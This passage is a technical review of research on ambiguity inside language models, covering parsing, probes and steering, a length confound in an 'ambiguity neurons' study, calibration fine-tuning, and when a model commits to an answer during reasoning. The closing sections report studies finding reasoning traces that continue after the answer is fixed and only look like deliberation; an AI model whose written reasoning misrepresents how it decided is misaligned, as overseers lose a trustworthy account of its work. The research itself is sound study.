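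The evidence for the new method is weaker on this point. Lubana and colleagues compared similarities and didn't intervene on the features for these sentences. The predictable part gave about the same similarities in ambiguous and unambiguous sentences, which they took as a good sign. But that part blends earlier words and changes slowly, so the similarities might match because it barely reflects the difference between the two kinds of sentence.

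### Limiting the number of parses

Language models underestimate how hard garden-path sentences are for people, possibly because they keep more parses than people do. The usual measure of a word's difficulty is surprisal, $-\log_2$ of its probability. In sentences like the one about the girl and the lamb, the words that settle the structure have about 4 bits more surprisal in GPT-2 than they do in the clear version. In ordinary text, each extra bit adds about 2 milliseconds to people's reading time. GPT-2 therefore predicts a delay of about 8 milliseconds, but the actual delay is almost forty times as long.

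Dropping the right parse should make the next word more surprising. Suppose the misleading parse has a probability of 0.9 and gives the word "was" a probability of 0.001, while the right parse has a probability of 0.1 and gives the word a probability of 0.2. The surprisal of "was" is then about 5.6 bits if the model keeps both parses, for a combined probability of 0.0209, and about 10 bits if it keeps only the misleading one.

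Nobody can simply tell GPT-2 to keep two parses, because it has no list of parses to shorten. Timkey and colleagues instead used recurrent neural network grammars, which predict each word together with an explicit parse. The probability of the next word $w$ is an average over the parses $s$ of the words so far:

$$P(w \mid \text{words}) = \sum_{s} P(w \mid s, \text{words})\,P(s \mid \text{words}).$$

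After every word, the program kept the $k$ most probable parses it had found and discarded the rest. Timkey and colleagues varied $k$ from 1 to 1,000 across 20 trained models and compared the predicted delays with reading times from 2,000 people.

The predicted effect grew when the models kept fewer parses and was largest at roughly 2 to 10, but it was smallest when they kept only one. This was because the single surviving parse was usually so poor that the models predicted "was" no better in the clear sentence than in the ambiguous one. At every setting, the predicted delays were far shorter than people's.

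Timkey and colleagues also removed by hand every parse that fitted the correct structure, leaving the models with only the misleading interpretation. The predicted delays were still far too short, because the models gave "was" too much probability even though it is ungrammatical under that interpretation. At 2 milliseconds a bit, a delay of 300 milliseconds would require 150 extra bits of surprisal, making the word $2^{150}$ times less likely. Timkey and colleagues conclude that human readers probably do something more, such as reanalysing the sentence.

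*An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) complicates that conclusion. After fine-tuning on one kind of garden-path sentence, GPT-2 small captured 54% to 73% of the human slowdown on that kind, and it improved on other kinds too. So next-word probabilities can account for much of the slowdown, at least in a model fine-tuned on garden-path sentences.

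Recurrent grammars are also a different kind of network from the transformers behind current assistants, and the test doesn't show how many parses a transformer keeps. It does show that a model can show little surprise when a sentence turns out to mean something else without having kept that meaning available. The grammars showed little surprise even after the researchers had removed it.

### Words with two senses

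The clearest evidence on single words comes from Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*. They put words such as "bank" into pairs of sentences, one for each sense, and ran the sentences through GPT-2-Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. At every layer, they measured the distance between a word's two hidden states by their angle, where 0 means the same direction. They also measured how far apart the next-word predictions were.

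In a second experiment, they copied a hidden state from one sentence into the other and let the model finish its calculation. The last three columns show the share of the model's ten most likely next words that then matched the sentence the hidden state came from.

| Model | Distance, early layers | Distance, middle | Distance, late | Match after copying, early | Match, middle | Match, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
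| GPT-2-Small | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 34% | 79% | 97% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 28% | 73% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 23% | 66% | 95% |

The hidden states for the two senses became less similar up to the middle layers and then somewhat more similar again, while the predictions kept diverging until the end. Similar hidden states in the late layers therefore don't mean that the model treats the two senses alike.

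The late matches of 95% or more are not very surprising, because the hidden state near the output already contains almost everything the model is about to predict, so copying it should copy the prediction too. They still show that the distinction remains after the distance has shrunk.

Some of the sentence pairs, such as "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs", are identical up to the ambiguous word. These models process text from left to right, so they compute the same hidden state for "pen" in both sentences. Scott and colleagues say they measured at the ambiguous word, but any difference between these two sentences has to come from a later word. In other pairs the earlier words differ, so part of the distance may reflect those words instead of the sense. A check with reordered sentences in Llama gave much smaller distances (0.22 in the middle layers), so word order alone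 doesn't explain the result.

Even without that problem, the experiment would not settle the main dispute. It compares sentences that each support one sense of a word, so it shows how a model separates "bank" by the river from "bank" for money, but not whether both senses stay active when a sentence fits either. Scott and colleagues say that syntactic, referential and pragmatic ambiguity remain open questions.

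### Invented words

To control the ambiguity, Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026), in *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, took pairs of words in cooking recipes or simple children's stories and replaced each pair with one invented word. They then trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on the altered text. "Structalade" was an ambiguous word that could mean either structure or marmalade, while "papango" was a general term that covered both mango and papaya. For the tests below, they replaced only half of the occurrences of each original word, so the models could learn the old words alongside the new.

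They then compared a neutral sentence, "This is another structalade, like the other one", with a version that ended "like the other marmelade" (their spelling). Let $x_0$ be the hidden state at the end of the neutral sentence, $x_y$ the one after a version that names the original word $y$, and $y$ itself stand for the neutral sentence with that word in place of the invented one. The shift towards that sense is

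$$\cos(x_y, y) - \cos(x_0, y),$$

which they averaged over the two original words.

The hidden states for the ambiguous words moved towards the named sense, mainly in the middle layers, while those for the general terms didn't move. In neutral sentences, the ambiguous words were already closer to whichever original word was more frequent, so the models seem to have had a default sense.

Regneri and colleagues suggest that a model may have to resolve an ambiguous word but can leave a general one open. They also offer the simpler explanation that mango and papaya are so alike that any shift would be hard to detect. Another problem is that the clarified sentence contains the word "marmelade", so its hidden state may move towards marmalade even if the model hasn't resolved "structalade".

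If the distinction holds in larger models, they may resolve ambiguous and underspecified requests at different times. An assistant asked to delete old files might settle whether "old" means old by date while it processes the request, but leave the cutoff open until it has to choose which files to delete. Nobody has tested this with requests like these.

### From sentences to instructions

Models are most likely to process an instruction in the same way when its readings differ in syntax. To test this with the request about horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget, a researcher could look for features that mark each syntactic structure, as Hanna and Mueller did, and check whether features for both structures are active before the model starts its database query.

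"Delete the old reports" has the same parse whether the employee means old by date or old by version. In both cases, "reports" is the object of "delete" and "old" describes the reports, so detectors for subjects and objects would respond identically. The readings differ in the employee's purpose, and the evidence for that may be in the shared folder or an earlier message instead of in the sentence.

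The researchers also looked at the models partway through a sentence. At the end of the fragment "After the politician signed the bill", either parse could still turn out to be right, so a model predicts the next word best if it gives weight to both. When a request is complete, no later word from the user will settle its meaning, and the model has to begin a response. It might keep both readings for several more sentences or drop one at the first word it writes, and tests on garden-path fragments can't show which.

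The studies of models' internals also used models that were small or had only been trained to continue text, without the later training that turns a model into an assistant. That training could affect how long a model holds a second reading, or only what the assistant writes about it.

A model can hold two readings at once without marking them as alternatives. Hanna and Mueller distinguish between representing an ambiguity and recognising it, and their experiments cover only representation. An assistant whose hidden states fit both meanings of "old" would still have no reason to ask which was intended without some signal that the two meanings conflict.

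## Whether ambiguity is registered inside the model

Hanna and Mueller found features that represented two competing readings of a sentence. A model's hidden states might also represent that there is more than one reading, much as a person can sense that a question is unclear before working out what it might mean.

The view that models detect ambiguity and answer anyway depends on this second kind of representation. Su and Cardie's models averaged only about 60% accuracy when they labelled questions in words as ambiguous or clear. If their hidden states separated the two far more accurately, the models would be registering much more ambiguity than their labels show.

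### Probes and steering

Most probes are logistic regressions. Given a hidden state $\mathbf{h}$, the probe computes

$$P(\text{ambiguous} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Researchers fit the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the offset $b$ on labelled examples and leave the language model unchanged. If the probe labels new examples correctly, the hidden states contain information that correlates with the label.

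A probe that separates ambiguous requests from clear ones may be detecting something other than ambiguity. Suppose the ambiguous examples are requests like "Delete the old reports" and the clear ones are requests like "Delete the reports from before last year". A probe could label every one correctly by detecting whether the request mentions a date. Even if a probe detects ambiguity, the model may not use that information, because its later layers may ignore the combination of activations that the probe found.

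Steering can test whether a direction $\mathbf{v}$ affects behaviour. The researcher adds a multiple of it to the hidden state:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{v}.$$

If adding an "ambiguity direction" makes the assistant ask which reports the employee means, the direction can influence whether it asks. But adding a large enough vector in almost any direction will change the output, so the result means little without a comparison, such as adding random vectors of the same size or adding the ambiguity direction on clear requests.

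### A strong signal in very few numbers

In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) report a signal that looks strong enough to support the view that models register ambiguity that their answers don't show. They tested instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B on questions from AmbigQA and from SituatedQA, a dataset of questions whose answers depend on a time or place. Each ambiguous question was paired with a clear one, for example "Who was the president in 1989?" with "Who was the president in 1989 in Russia?"

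The researchers averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in each question at layer 14, then trained a probe on the averages from 400 questions of each kind. On 1,000 new questions of each kind, the probes were 91% to 97% accurate. Other methods, most of which prompted the models to identify the ambiguity themselves, scored 47% to 62% on the same test.

The probes needed only a few of the numbers, or dimensions, that make up the hidden state. Zhang and colleagues ranked the dimensions by the size of their weights in the probe and added random noise to those at the top. Accuracy fell sharply after they disturbed one dimension in Mistral or Gemma, or three in LLaMA. They call these dimensions "ambiguity-encoding neurons". New probes that used only these dimensions did almost as well as those that used the whole hidden state.

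The noise test shows that the probe relied on these dimensions, but not that the model did, because Zhang and colleagues added the noise to the averages after the model had computed them. To test the models themselves, they steered each one on 500 ambiguous questions it had previously answered directly, and measured how often it now refused or asked for clarification.

| Model | Dataset | Probe accuracy, all dimensions | Probe accuracy, one to three dimensions | Abstained, steering one to three | Abstained, steering all |
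|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | AmbigQA | 93.3% | 90.3% | 18.0% | 68.8% |
| Mistral 7B | SituatedQA | 94.1% | 92.4% | 23.8% | 73.6% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | AmbigQA | 90.7% | 88.6% | 52.0% | 62.8% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | SituatedQA | 95.4% | 94.0% | 50.4% | 93.2% |
| Gemma 7B | AmbigQA | 95.3% | 92.0% | 13.2% | 53.6% |
| Gemma 7B | SituatedQA | 97.1% | 96.9% | 11.6% | 56.8% |

The signal also appeared early. Probes trained at each layer reached nearly their full accuracy before layer 5, and in Gemma the single dimension was enough for 90% accuracy by layer 2. Taken at face value, this means a model detects ambiguity almost as soon as it starts processing a question, long before it chooses an answer.

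### Massive activations

Mistral 7B's single dimension, number 2070, was already known to contain the model's "massive activations". *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that a handful of numbers in a model's hidden states are thousands of times larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was about 2,600, while the median was 0.2. These activations occur in a few fixed dimensions and on a few tokens, typically the first token and sometimes punctuation or words like "of".

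Massive activations carry almost no information about the input. When Sun and colleagues set four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B, the model could no longer predict text at all, but replacing them with their average values hardly changed performance. The model therefore needs these activations, even though they don't have to vary with the input. Sun and colleagues also found that later tokens direct much of their attention to the tokens that hold massive activations, so these activations work like a constant built into the network.

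Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated this test on more models, including Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B v0.3, whose instruction-tuned form Zhang and colleagues used. Owen's team measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On one collection of text, Mistral's perplexity stayed at 4.99 when they substituted the averages but rose to about 26 million when they substituted zeros.

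In most models, a massive activation on the first token can't reflect whether a question is ambiguous. These models begin every input with the same special token, and later words can't affect that token's hidden state, so it is identical for every question.

### A probe that may be measuring length

The average over a question's tokens can still differ, because its length differs. Let $c$ be the constant on the first token, $m$ the average of the same dimension over the other tokens, and $T$ the number of tokens. The average that goes into the probe is

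$$\bar{h} = \frac{c + (T-1)m}{T} \approx \frac{c}{T}$$

when $m$ is small. With $c = 300$, a question of 9 tokens gives about 33 and one of 13 tokens gives about 23. That is a large gap, since nine in ten of the numbers that Sun and colleagues measured were around 1 or smaller. If a chat template adds twenty tokens to both inputs, the averages become 10.3 and 9.1, which a probe could still tell apart because the constant barely varies.

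The clear questions were the ambiguous ones with added details, so they were usually longer. A probe that had learned only to label shorter questions as ambiguous would therefore beat chance on these pairs. This explanation is an inference from the two papers, and neither paper tested it.

The value of 300 is realistic for LLaMA. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (Raman, Sharma and Zhang, 2025) lists the two largest massive activations in several models. In LLaMA 3.1 8B they are −300.5 and −274.75, both on the first token.

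| Model | Dimensions the probe relied on | Overlap with massive activations |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2070 | The dimension that Sun and colleagues identified |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 788, 1384, 4062 | 788 and 1384 are the two that Raman and colleagues list |
| Gemma 7B | 1995 | Unconfirmed |

This can hardly be a coincidence, because three dimensions picked at random from the 4,096 in LLaMA's hidden states would include both 788 and 1384 only about once in 2.8 million tries. It's unclear whether the third dimension, 4062, holds a massive activation, because Raman and colleagues list only the top two.

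Gemma 7B is harder to judge. Owen and colleagues found massive activations in it only when the input included the beginning-of-text token, and they describe the pattern across its layers as unusual. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) explains part of the difference. In most models, the first token's hidden state suddenly becomes very large at some layer, whereas in Gemma 7B it is large from the start and the other tokens' hidden states shrink. Averaging could produce the same link with length in either case, but only if dimension 1995 is one of the dimensions with large values.

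This explanation also fits how early the probes become accurate. *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) traced the massive activations of Llama-3-8B and Mistral 7B to layer 2, and *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) describes them as emerging abruptly in one layer instead of building up. A probe that depended on them would become accurate within the first few layers, as these probes did. If the explanation is right, the early signal shows when the constant appears and isn't evidence that the models detect ambiguity early.

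Differences in question length would also produce several findings that seem to support the original interpretation. Zhang and colleagues found the same dimensions on both datasets, but the clear questions in both have added words. These dimensions differed more between ambiguous and clear questions than other dimensions did, as they would if a huge constant were divided by two different lengths. Probes using one to three dimensions also classified 89% to 99% of 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, as clear. Trivia questions tend to be longer than search queries, so a length detector would usually classify them as clear too.

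### How far length could go

Length may not explain everything. Both example pairs that Zhang and colleagues give for their datasets differ by only two words. If the lengths of each kind of question follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two tokens, and the clear questions are two tokens longer on average, the best cut-off on length classifies only 69% of the questions correctly. Reaching 90% would take a difference of about five tokens, and reaching Gemma's 96.9% on SituatedQA would take more than seven. Zhang and colleagues don't report the lengths, so we can't tell which of these differences is closest to the real one.

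The average also includes every other token in the question. Dimension 2070 could carry real information about ambiguity on those tokens, in which case its massive activation on the first token would be irrelevant. In Mistral, Sun and colleagues also found massive activations on words with little meaning, such as "of", so a rewrite that adds such a word could raise the average instead of lowering it.

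The probes that used the whole hidden state could have relied on other shortcuts. One ambiguous question in the paper asks about the prime minister of "iraq", in lowercase, as people type into a search engine. If whoever wrote the clear versions also corrected the capitalization, a probe could use it to tell the two versions apart in many pairs.

One simple check would be to count the tokens in each of the 2,000 test questions and see how well the count alone separates them. Another would be to leave the first token out of the average. *Llama Scope* (2024), a set of sparse autoencoders for LLaMA 3.1 8B, similarly excludes the beginning-of-text token from its training data. If a single dimension still separated the questions without that token, and did so among questions of equal length, the case for an ambiguity signal would be much stronger.

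### What the steering changed

The steering results don't depend on the probe's accuracy, so they could still show that models use an ambiguity signal. But the steering direction mixed several differences. Zhang and colleagues took the main direction of variation across a group of ambiguous questions on which the model had abstained and a group of clear questions that it had answered. That direction could represent ambiguity or being about to refuse. They also added a suffix to each input to encourage the desired style of response, and they again averaged over all tokens, so length may also have affected the direction.

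A cleaner test would compare the ambiguous questions the model answered with those on which it abstained, or vary the ambiguity while holding the response fixed.

The responses after steering look more like refusals than recognition of ambiguity. When asked who the current prime minister of Iraq is, the steered Gemma responds that it has no access to real-time information, and when asked for the most viewed video on YouTube, the steered LLaMA responds that it can't search for a specific video. Of the paper's three examples, only Mistral's response to a question about which team has won the most men's world cups mentions that the answer depends on context. The judge, GPT-4.1, was told to accept refusals for lack of information, so the abstention rates include responses that never identify a second reading.

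Changing three numbers out of thousands and getting 52% abstention is still striking. But if those numbers hold massive activations, they are unusually important to the model's basic functioning, and changing them could affect many behaviours. Zhang and colleagues compared these dimensions with the 50 or 100 that had the largest probe weights and with the whole hidden state. A comparison with random directions of the same size would have shown whether the effect was specific.

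Steering in reverse turned between 17% and 56% of abstentions into direct answers. This makes it less likely that steering simply damages the model, since damage probably wouldn't produce more answers when the steering is reversed. The result is consistent with a direction that controls willingness to answer, whether or not ambiguity normally determines that willingness.

To separate those two possibilities, researchers need to steer on clear questions as well. If steering makes a model abstain just as often on "Who was the president in 1989 in Russia?", it affects caution in general. Because Zhang and colleagues would steer only when their classifier flagged a question, they checked for side effects by testing whether it wrongly flagged clear ones. So they don't show what steering does to a clear question.

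### Reading one token instead of averaging

Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, make that comparison part of their method. They used AmbiEnt, a dataset of ambiguous sentences and clarified rewrites that Alisa Liu and colleagues released in 2023. "John and Anna are married", for example, becomes either "John and Anna are both married" or "John and Anna are married to each other". Their 1,133 pairs cover four kinds of ambiguity:

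- 621 pragmatic pairs, where the doubt is about what the speaker is doing. "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" can express a worry or break bad news.
- 305 lexical pairs, where a word has two senses.
- 112 scopal pairs, such as "The novel has not been banned in many schools". Either few schools have banned it, or many have not.
- 95 syntactic pairs, such as "There will be more interesting seminars".

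They put each sentence into a prompt that defined ambiguity, gave eight labelled examples and asked whether the sentence was ambiguous, yes or no. For each training pair $i$ and each layer $\ell$, they then took the hidden state for the ambiguous sentence, $\mathbf{a}_{i,\ell}$, and subtracted the one for its clear partner, $\mathbf{b}_{i,\ell}$. The direction for each kind of ambiguity $c$ is the average of these differences over its pairs:

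$$\mathbf{v}_{c,\ell} = \operatorname{mean}_{i \in c}\left[\mathbf{a}_{i,\ell} - \mathbf{b}_{i,\ell}\right].$$

What the two sentences share, such as the topic of marriage, mostly cancels out, leaving the average difference that the clarification makes.

They took every hidden state at the token just after the colon in the final "Answer:". This avoids the problem with averaging, because the constant on the first token never enters the calculation and nothing is divided by the number of tokens. The hidden state at that point can still reflect the whole sentence, since later tokens can draw on everything before them.

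### Measuring whether the effect is selective

Nikas and colleagues wanted a direction that affects the model's judgment of ambiguous sentences more than its judgment of clear ones. They measured how strongly a model leans towards calling a sentence $s$ ambiguous with

$$\psi(s) = \log P(\text{Yes} \mid s) - \log P(\text{No} \mid s).$$

They then pushed the hidden state along the direction, pushed it equally far the opposite way, and took the difference between the two scores. The selectivity of the direction is the average difference for ambiguous sentences minus the average for clear ones:

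$$\text{Sel} = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{amb}}\left[\psi_{+}(s) - \psi_{-}(s)\right] - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{clear}}\left[\psi_{+}(s) - \psi_{-}(s)\right].$$

Suppose steering raises the score for a typical ambiguous sentence from −0.5 to 1.5 and the score for a typical clear one from −2.0 to −0.8. The shifts are 2.0 and 1.2, so the selectivity is 0.8. A direction that only made the model answer yes more often would shift both scores by the same amount, so its selectivity would be zero.

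They tested seven models, from Qwen3.5-4B to Llama-3.3-70B, at eleven strengths between 0.1% and 200% of a hidden state's typical size. In every model, selectivity was highest in the early to middle layers. This is compatible with a model registering ambiguity fairly early, after the first few layers but before it has settled on its next word.

Nikas and colleagues acknowledge that the effects were weak. They also chose a layer by averaging selectivity over all eleven push strengths. The strongest pushes were twice as large as the hidden state, and because large pushes tend to have large effects, a few of them may have largely determined which layer was chosen. Picking the layer with the highest score also tends to overstate its selectivity, because the highest score is partly due to chance.

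In one of their examples, a model without steering was asked when the current Dalai Lama was born. It answered 1935 and said there was no ambiguity. With the ambiguity direction added, it called the phrase "slightly ambiguous" and supported this by inventing a fifteenth Dalai Lama, supposedly born in 1965 and chosen as successor in 2011. It still answered 1935, but lowered its confidence from 5 to 4 out of 5. Steering made the model more likely to call the question ambiguous without improving its ability to tell whether it was.

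### Confounds that remain

Reading a single token removes the arithmetic link with length, but the hidden state there could still reflect length, because many of the rewrites are longer and a model can represent how much text it has processed. This is probably a smaller problem than in the averaged states. The prompt is well over a hundred tokens long, so a few extra tokens make little difference, and some rewrites, such as "I'm worried the cat was hit by a car", add none.

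Style could matter more. One of the clarified versions is "It is not the case that the novel has been banned in many schools", which people seldom say. If the rewrites are generally stiffer than the originals, the average difference will also reflect how natural the wording is. The training pairs can't separate this from ambiguity, because the ambiguous sentence is nearly always the more natural one.

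The prompt is also a problem, because at the token after "Answer:" the model is about to output "Yes" or "No". If it can judge ambiguity at all, the hidden states there will differ partly because the upcoming answers differ, and shifting them along that difference will favour "Yes". Selectivity guards against a uniform shift towards "Yes", and the chosen layers are well before the output. But the measurement would be more convincing if the direction came from a prompt that didn't ask about ambiguity.

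Settling the dispute about noticing also requires such a prompt. Like Su and Cardie's labelling task, this task told the models to look for ambiguity, while an employee who types "Delete the old reports" gives no such instruction. To find out whether the assistant registers the ambiguity anyway, researchers could measure how far its hidden state lies along the direction while it carries out the request, and compare the result with the same measurement for a clear request of similar length and style.

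### Fine-tuning along the ambiguity directions

Nikas and colleagues were mainly interested in confidence. A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. An ambiguous question should lower a model's confidence, because the user may have meant another reading. They therefore asked whether the ambiguity directions could help correct overconfidence.

Steering alone helped only sometimes. The ambiguity direction beat most of the 20 random directions used for comparison in some settings, but not consistently. A sentiment direction had very little effect.

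Their main method, DART, changes the model's weights instead. It builds on LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to a model and leaves the original weights alone. During training, DART compares the new hidden state $\mathbf{h}_i$ for each example with the original one $\mathbf{h}_{0,i}$ at the selected layer. Let $\mathbf{P}$ be the projection onto the space spanned by the four ambiguity directions, so that $\mathbf{I} - \mathbf{P}$ keeps only the part of a change that lies outside it. The loss for example $i$ is

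$$\mathcal{L}_i = (1-\lambda_i)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE},i} + \lambda_i\left\|(\mathbf{I}-\mathbf{P})(\mathbf{h}_i - \mathbf{h}_{0,i})\right\|^2.$$

The first term is the ordinary penalty for giving the right answer too little probability. The second penalises all changes except those along the four ambiguity directions. The weight $\lambda_i$ is the probability that the model currently gives to the right answer. When that probability is 0.9, the second term gets 90% of the weight, so the model mostly learns to avoid changes outside those directions. When it is 0.2, the model mostly learns the right answer.

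The table shows results for Llama-3.3-70B on 5,036 questions from AmbigQA. Calibration error is roughly the average gap between confidence and accuracy. AUC-EURO measures how useful the confidence is for deciding when to rely on an answer, and F1 measures how well the answers match the expected ones. "Random DART" replaces the ambiguity directions with random ones.

| Method | Calibration error (lower is better) | AUC-EURO (higher is better) | F1 (higher is better) |
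|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.543 | 0.540 | 0.554 |
| Steering | 0.458 | 0.599 | 0.504 |
| LoRA | 0.127 | 0.777 | 0.628 |
| Random DART | 0.136 | 0.774 | 0.614 |
| DART | 0.090 | 0.778 | 0.596 |

DART had the lowest calibration error, but ordinary LoRA achieved 92% of that reduction without using any ambiguity directions. One likely reason is that Nikas and colleagues trained the model on the answer to each reading of an ambiguous question, which teaches it to spread its probability across those answers. The fairest test of the directions is the comparison with random DART, which had an error of 0.136, compared with 0.090 for DART. So the directions do help somewhat, although the other two measures show almost no benefit or a small loss.

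The pattern was similar on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. DART was better calibrated than LoRA across models of different families and sizes, with little change in accuracy. Simple corrections applied afterwards, such as the temperature scaling Khan used for the robot, also removed much of the calibration error, and combining them with LoRA or DART often reduced it further.

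The improvement on MMLU makes it less likely that the directions represent ambiguity specifically. MMLU's exam questions mostly have one clear meaning, and wrong answers usually result from missing knowledge. If moving along the ambiguity directions improves a model's confidence estimates on these questions, the directions may represent uncertainty in general. Nikas and colleagues say they did not separate ambiguity from uncertainty or difficulty, and that DART's success doesn't prove they found representations of ambiguity as such.

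An assistant should respond differently to those kinds of doubt. It should ask the employee if it can't tell which reports they mean, and look in the folder if it doesn't know whether a report has a newer version. The assistant could use a signal that rises in both cases to decide when to slow down, but not to decide whether a clarifying question would help.

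## When the choice becomes fixed in written reasoning

An assistant that reasons before it acts might write twenty sentences about the old reports before deleting any. If its preference for reading "old" by date stops changing after the second sentence, the other eighteen don't affect which reading it chooses. But if its preference is still changing near the end, something it notices while reasoning can still change which files it deletes.

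The text of a reasoning trace doesn't directly show when a model's choice becomes fixed, because the model can favour an answer long before writing it down. Researchers therefore stop the trace at many points and measure which answer the model would give at each one.

### Log-odds before a verdict

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, took this measurement after every token. They scored a possible continuation $y$ of the text so far, $x$, by its log probability, $S(y \mid x) = \log p(y \mid x)$.

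An answer can have several wordings, so they add up the probabilities of the wordings before taking the logarithm. In a yes-or-no task, the log-odds are then

$$\delta(x) = S(\text{yes} \mid x) - S(\text{no} \mid x).$$

A value of 0 means the two answers are equally likely. A value of 2 means "yes" is about 7.4 times as likely as "no", or 88% against 12% if those are the only options.

The model commits at the first token where its eventual answer is ahead by at least 2, provided the other answer never overtakes it before the verdict. The lead is the number of tokens from that point to the verdict.

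Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on very simple sums. In three versions of the task, the model had to decide whether the sum of four numbers was even by filling in a five-line form with two partial sums, the total, the word "even" or "odd", and a verdict. In a fourth version, it had to decide whether one pair of numbers had a larger sum than another.

| Task | Tokens up to the verdict | Mean lead | Mean lead in a stricter rerun | Accuracy of a simple live rule |
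|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even total | 43.1 | 17.4 | 3.5 | 52% |
| Even total, reworded prompt | 53.8 | 19.7 | 4.7 | 52% |
| Even total, "affirmative" or "negative" | 41.3 | 17.2 | 4.2 | 51% |
| Larger sum | 36.6 | 31.1 | 13.7 | 95% |

The model's preference settled before the verdict in every version. For the even totals, though, the form has the model write "even" or "odd" on the line before the verdict, so the lead of three or four tokens may just be the gap between that word and the verdict. The larger-sum result is harder to explain this way, because with a lead of 31 tokens out of 37, the model typically favoured its final answer before it had worked out both sums. People can often guess at a glance which pair has the larger sum but not whether a total is even, and the same may be true of the model.

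An early preference can be wrong. The model got ten of the 64 larger-sum questions wrong, and in eight of those it had committed to the wrong answer an average of 18.6 tokens before the verdict.

The last column of the table shows how hard it is to detect commitment as it happens. The live rule declares a commitment as soon as one answer leads by at least 2 and has led for three tokens in a row. On the even totals, that answer was the final one only about half the time, no better than chance, because one answer often took a clear lead and then lost it. Rules that Zhang and colleagues tuned on some of the rerun's traces correctly predicted 90% to 100% of the final answers on the others.

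Attempts to change the answer by steering rarely succeeded. At the strongest setting, 68% of the steered states moved in the intended direction, but the average shift was 0.115, while the favourite answer typically led by about 2.6. The favourite changed in 1.6% of cases, and no final answer changed in a small test that let the model finish writing.

### An agent choosing its next move

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured when a model's choice of action became fixed during its reasoning. The model, gpt-oss-20b, had to navigate a small maze drawn in text, collecting a key and opening a door on the way to a goal. It typically wrote about 1,500 tokens of reasoning before each move. For each of 1,276 moves, the researchers cut the reasoning off at up to 80 points, forced the model to choose left, right, up or down at each point, and recorded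 the probability of each direction.

The paper defines commitment as the first point after which the most probable move never changes, with no minimum margin required. The median commitment point came 49% of the way through the reasoning, and the most probable move changed an average of 6.0 times before commitment. In 753 cases, the trace also contained a sentence that settled on the move. The forced choice almost always stabilised before that sentence, with a median lead of 523 tokens.

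The definition would give a figure of about halfway through the reasoning even if there were no moment of decision. If a preference has a steady 2% chance of changing at each of 80 checks, its last change will come, on average, about halfway through. The preferences in the maze did become firmer, but gradually. The chance of a change at the next check fell from 13.3% in the first tenth of the reasoning to 1.9% in the last. Even when the model gave its eventual move a probability above 0.9, there was still an 8.9% chance that its preference would change again before the end.

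Commitment in this sense describes a single trace, and a different next sentence could have reversed it. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence to unfinished traces that declared the model's second-favourite move correct. When the eventual move had a probability below 0.7, the model always switched to the suggested one. At 0.95 or more, it still switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the preference only 9.6% of the time. A model that has settled on one reading of an instruction might therefore give it up if it wrote or read something that favoured the other, though most clues an agent would find in a folder are weaker than a flat statement of the answer.

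Changing the hidden states directly had much less effect, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Steering towards a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, as often as steering in a random direction did.

### An answer after every sentence

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, closed the model's reasoning after each sentence and made it answer at once. They report that Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32% of queries and wrote 760 more tokens, on average, after the last change. The results for the four tasks are so different that the averages hide most of what they found:

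| Task | Answer never changed | Average number of changes | Average tokens after the last change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a software tool | 97.7% | 0.21 | 647 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 58.6% | 3.59 | 555 |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 0.85 | 148 |
| Mathematics with a numeric answer | 19.4% | 7.15 | 847 |

In a plain average of the first column, answers change in 43% of queries, not 32%. The lower figure probably comes from smoothing, which ignores a change unless the new answer lasts for several sentences, and from the smaller number of mathematics problems in the sample. Smoothing removes brief changes that don't mean much, but it also makes the model's answers look more stable.

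The paper's title fits tool choice much better than mathematics, where four in five answers changed at least once. An unchanged answer also doesn't show that the reasoning was only an explanation after the fact, because genuine checking would leave a correct first guess unchanged. Datta and colleagues did find that much of the later text was unnecessary. With a probe trained to detect when the answer had settled, they could cut about 500 tokens per query with less than a 2% loss in accuracy.

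### Reasoning that continues after the answer has formed

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the written reasoning of nine open models with their hidden states on seven reasoning benchmarks. At the end of each reasoning step, they converted the hidden states into word probabilities, as if the model were about to write its next word. They counted the model as committed if the correct answer had a probability above 0.3, and checked whether that answer had appeared in the text yet. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps.

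They sorted the disagreements with five detectors, which flagged 168,302 events. The largest group, 58.0%, were what they call confabulated steps, where the probability hardly moves while the model goes on writing. They think the answer is usually fixed by then and the text only looks like deliberation.

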